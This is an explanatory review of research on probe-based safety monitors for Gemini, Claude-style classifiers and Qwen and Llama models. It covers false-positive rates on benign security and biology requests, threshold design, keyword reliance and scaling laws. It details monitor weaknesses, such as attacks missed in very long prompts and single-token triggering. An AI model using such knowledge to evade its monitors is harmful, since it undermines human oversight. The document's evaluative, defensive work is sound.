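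Cunningham and colleagues compare the 0.05% with the 0.38% reported in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), where an earlier system raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points on 5,000 random conversations, or about 19 more refusals. The improvement looks much smaller against the newer paper's production figures for its own versions of earlier designs. The older design refused 0.073% of traffic, and a two-stage system without a probe refused 0.036%. The systems guarded different models, so small differences mean little. The probe's clearer benefit was that it cut compute about eightfold compared with the two-stage system.

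An overall flag rate can also hide errors on particular groups of users. Cunningham and colleagues set the thresholds of a probe and two separate classifiers so that each flagged 0.1% of WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. They found that the probe still flagged more benign scientific requests than the classifiers did, but don't report how many more.

### Benign training data for Gemini's probes

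Google DeepMind has deployed probes in Gemini to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Harmless security work often resembles an attack, so Kramár, Engels and colleagues (*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, 2026) trained their probes on several kinds of benign input. These included ordinary user traffic, synthetic conversations that discuss security without becoming malicious, and security questions that superficially resemble attacks, such as how the 2017 Equifax breach worked.

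The researchers chose each probe's threshold to minimise a weighted error that counted the false-positive rate on ordinary prompts ten times as heavily as the rate of missed attacks. They gave false positives on the security look-alikes a much lower weight because they considered occasional errors there acceptable, but this weight had no effect because the data used to set the threshold contained no look-alikes.

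The table gives false-positive rates on separate test data. The selected probe is the one the researchers chose for further experiments.

| Detector | Ordinary coding prompts | Security questions | Security conversations | Very long coding prompts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Selected probe | 0.7% | 6.7% | 11.5% | 1.2% |
| Linear probe, average over the prompt | 1.1% | 11.4% | 8.2% | 0.5% |
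| Linear probe, highest running average | 1.0% | 16.8% | 75.4% | 13.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, asked to classify | 0.3% | 14.1% | 19.7% | 0.7% |

The selected probe flagged harmless security questions nearly ten times as often as ordinary coding prompts. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a full language model, made even more errors on these questions, so the difficulty isn't unique to probes. The results for look-alikes are imprecise because the samples appear to be small. Nearly all the published rates are multiples of 1/149 for the questions and 1/61 for the conversations, which suggests that the selected probe raised about ten false alarms on 149 questions and seven on 61 conversations.

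Errors like these would barely raise the overall false-positive rate. If 1% of harmless requests were security questions and the selected probe flagged the rest as often as ordinary coding prompts, its overall false-positive rate would be 0.99 × 0.7% + 0.01 × 6.7% = 0.76%. But someone who asked only harmless security questions would set off the monitor about once in every 15 requests. Kramár and colleagues give no false-positive rate for the deployed probes, so it isn't clear how closely these test results match their performance in use.

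### Why a single term can trigger an alarm

The two linear probes in the table differ in how they combine token scores. The probe that averages scores over the whole prompt raised few false alarms but missed 99% of attacks placed in very long prompts. The probe that takes the highest running average caught 98% of those attacks but raised many more false alarms, because a longer text has more chances to produce a high score. If each passage of a harmless text has an independent probability *q* of scoring too high, the probability of a false alarm over *n* passages is 1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ. With *q* = 0.01%, this is 1% for 100 passages and 63% for 10,000.

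This problem particularly affects monitors that can interrupt a reply, because they must keep scoring the text as the model writes it. He, Sel and colleagues (2026) argue in *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* that the usual training method also turns such probes into keyword detectors. Each training label applies to a whole exchange, which averages about 3,000 tokens in their weapons data, and most tokens in a harmful exchange are innocuous, so the probe must learn which ones matter.

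Cunningham et al.'s probe first averages token scores over windows of 16 tokens. Training weights each window's error in proportion to exp(*z*), where *z* is the window's average score, so the highest-scoring windows dominate. The probe can then reduce its error by giving high scores to the names of pathogens and toxins, which are common in harmful exchanges. Biologists use the same names, so their benign text can trigger false alarms. He et al. report that these false alarms persisted even though the earlier probe's training data included plenty of benign technical text.

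Their alternative scores an exchange by the average of its eight highest windows. It also adds a penalty during training for uneven window scores:

penalty = Σ *pₜ*(*zₜ* − *μ*)² / Σ *pₜ*

Here *zₜ* is the score of the window ending at token *t*, *pₜ* is a weight that is larger for more suspicious windows, and *μ* is the weighted average score. The penalty applies only to harmless exchanges, where an isolated spike is probably a false alarm. Harmful exchanges can contain several separate suspicious passages, and detection got worse when the penalty was also applied to them.

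Even when the score averages the top eight windows, a single token can determine the result, because neighbouring windows overlap. If one token scores 32 and all the others score 0, each of the 16 windows containing that token averages 2, and so do the top eight. Only the penalty directly discourages this pattern, yet most of the improvement came from averaging the top windows. The method may therefore work for a reason other than the one He and colleagues propose.

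### Tests on benign technical conversations

Their main measure is the average true-positive rate as the false-positive rate rises from 0.1% to 10%, with each tenfold increase counting equally. Random guessing would score about 0.02. The table gives results for three probes on Qwen3 8B. The harmless exchanges were ordinary WildChat conversations in one test and conversations about biology in the other. The first two rows use He and colleagues' own versions of the Gemini and Anthropic designs, and the biology scores in those rows are calculated from the published averages.

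| Probe | Ordinary conversations | Biology conversations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini design | 0.93 | 0.17 |
| Anthropic design | 0.87 | 0.35 |
| Top eight windows with penalty | 0.94 | 0.67 |

The new probe scored barely higher than the Gemini design on ordinary conversations, but almost four times as high on biology conversations. The harmful exchanges also differed between the tests, so the drop from one column to the other isn't due to the harmless conversations alone.

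On Llama 3.1 8B, the new method raised AUROC only from 0.974 to 0.982, averaged over the same two tests. He et al. report a 35.55% gain in the true-positive rate at 1% false positives, which appears to mean percentage points. As with the earlier probes, a small change near the top of the AUROC scale can matter a great deal for a monitor.

The chemistry tests compared the same harmful requests with different sets of harmless ones. The new probe scored 0.999 against university and school exam questions, 0.88 against random WildChat requests, and 0.68 against chemistry questions that real users had asked. Exam questions, though full of technical terms, are evidently poor substitutes for what chemists and students ask a chatbot.

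A further test checked whether the probes relied on keywords. The researchers combined 64 terms associated with biological weapons with 12 innocent contexts, such as crossword clues and requests to fix a typo, and kept the 448 prompts that a language model rated clearly innocent. Every probe had a lower AUROC than in the main biology tests, and the new probe beat the Anthropic design by only 1.5 to 2.7 percentage points on two models. A language model fine-tuned as a classifier also did worse, so reliance on keywords isn't limited to probes.

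The new probe correctly did not flag a novelist's question about whether "Neo-Ebola" was too derivative a name for a fictional disease. But most of the probes still flagged requests for advice on *Plague Inc.*, a game about spreading a disease. He and colleagues also found that their method still performs worse in long professional conversations dense with technical terms. Requiring agreement between windows can't help much in these conversations, because many parts of them look suspicious.

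### Larger models and more labels

More training data helps a probe distinguish look-alikes if the data contains enough of them. Wu and Wei (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, built over 500,000 pairs of harmful and harmless requests by having Claude rewrite requests from public collections. Each harmless version shares as many words as possible with the harmful one. In one pair, the harmful request asks which home printer makes passable twenty-pound notes, and the harmless version asks the same about stage money. The median pair differs by seven words.

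They trained Anthropic-style probes on seven Qwen2.5 base models. With a million labelled requests, the error on new pairs closely followed

1 − AUROC = 0.054 × *N*^(−0.412)

where *N* is the number of parameters in billions. Each doubling of model size therefore cuts the error by about 25%. The formula gives an AUROC of 0.977 for the 7B model and 0.991 for the 72B model. Larger models also needed far fewer labels to reach the same AUROC.

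| Model | Labels for AUROC 0.90 | Labels for AUROC 0.95 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5B | 560,000 | not reached with a million |
| 3B | 1,400 | 28,000 |
| 7B | 920 | 19,000 |
| 72B | 120 | 790 |

Even an AUROC of 0.991 leaves many errors at a strict threshold. If scores followed normal distributions with equal spread, the 72B probe would catch about 84% of harmful requests while flagging 1% of their benign look-alikes, and about 60% while flagging 0.1%. In practice, a higher error rate could be acceptable on close look-alikes than on ordinary requests, because close look-alikes are presumably much rarer.

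Some of the gain from extra labels may come from the probe learning how the pairs were made. Wu and Wei kept both halves of each pair in the same split, but they wrote an average of nearly three pairs per original request, so versions of the same request could appear in both training and test data. Their filters also banned words such as "illegal" from the harmful requests and phrases such as "without getting caught" from the harmless ones. A probe could learn these rules and use them on the test pairs, but real users' requests wouldn't follow them.

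Training a probe on more data of the same kind doesn't always improve it. Cunningham and colleagues trained theirs on about a quarter of their exchanges and found that using more didn't help.

### Real traffic and constructed pairs

Running a monitor on real traffic shows how often it interrupts users, whose requests vary in length and subject in ways that no test designer would anticipate. Measuring how many harmful requests it misses is much harder. In the example with one harmful request in 10,000 and a true-positive rate of 80%, the monitor misses 20 harmful requests per million, so a reviewer would have to read about 50,000 unflagged requests to find one. Reviewing flagged requests is easier, but reviewers may not be able to tell from the text whether a question about a software flaw came from an attacker or from someone trying to fix it. Outsiders can't check these judgments because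 companies rarely publish users' conversations.

Constructed pairs let researchers decide in advance which requests are harmful and hold the topic or wording fixed. Schwarz used same-topic pairs to find that a probe was responding mainly to the topic, which a flag rate would not reveal. But a false-positive rate on such pairs doesn't predict the number of false alarms in use unless researchers also know how common similar requests are. Small sets also can't establish very low rates. Schwarz's main set has 70 harmless inputs, but showing with 95% confidence that a false-positive rate is below 0.05% requires about 6,000 with no false alarms.

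He et al. collected chemistry questions by searching real WildChat conversations for chemistry terms, then used a language model and manual inspection to confirm that each question was harmless. The questions have realistic wording and fairly reliable labels, but discarding doubtful requests also removes the borderline cases on which a monitor is most likely to make mistakes.
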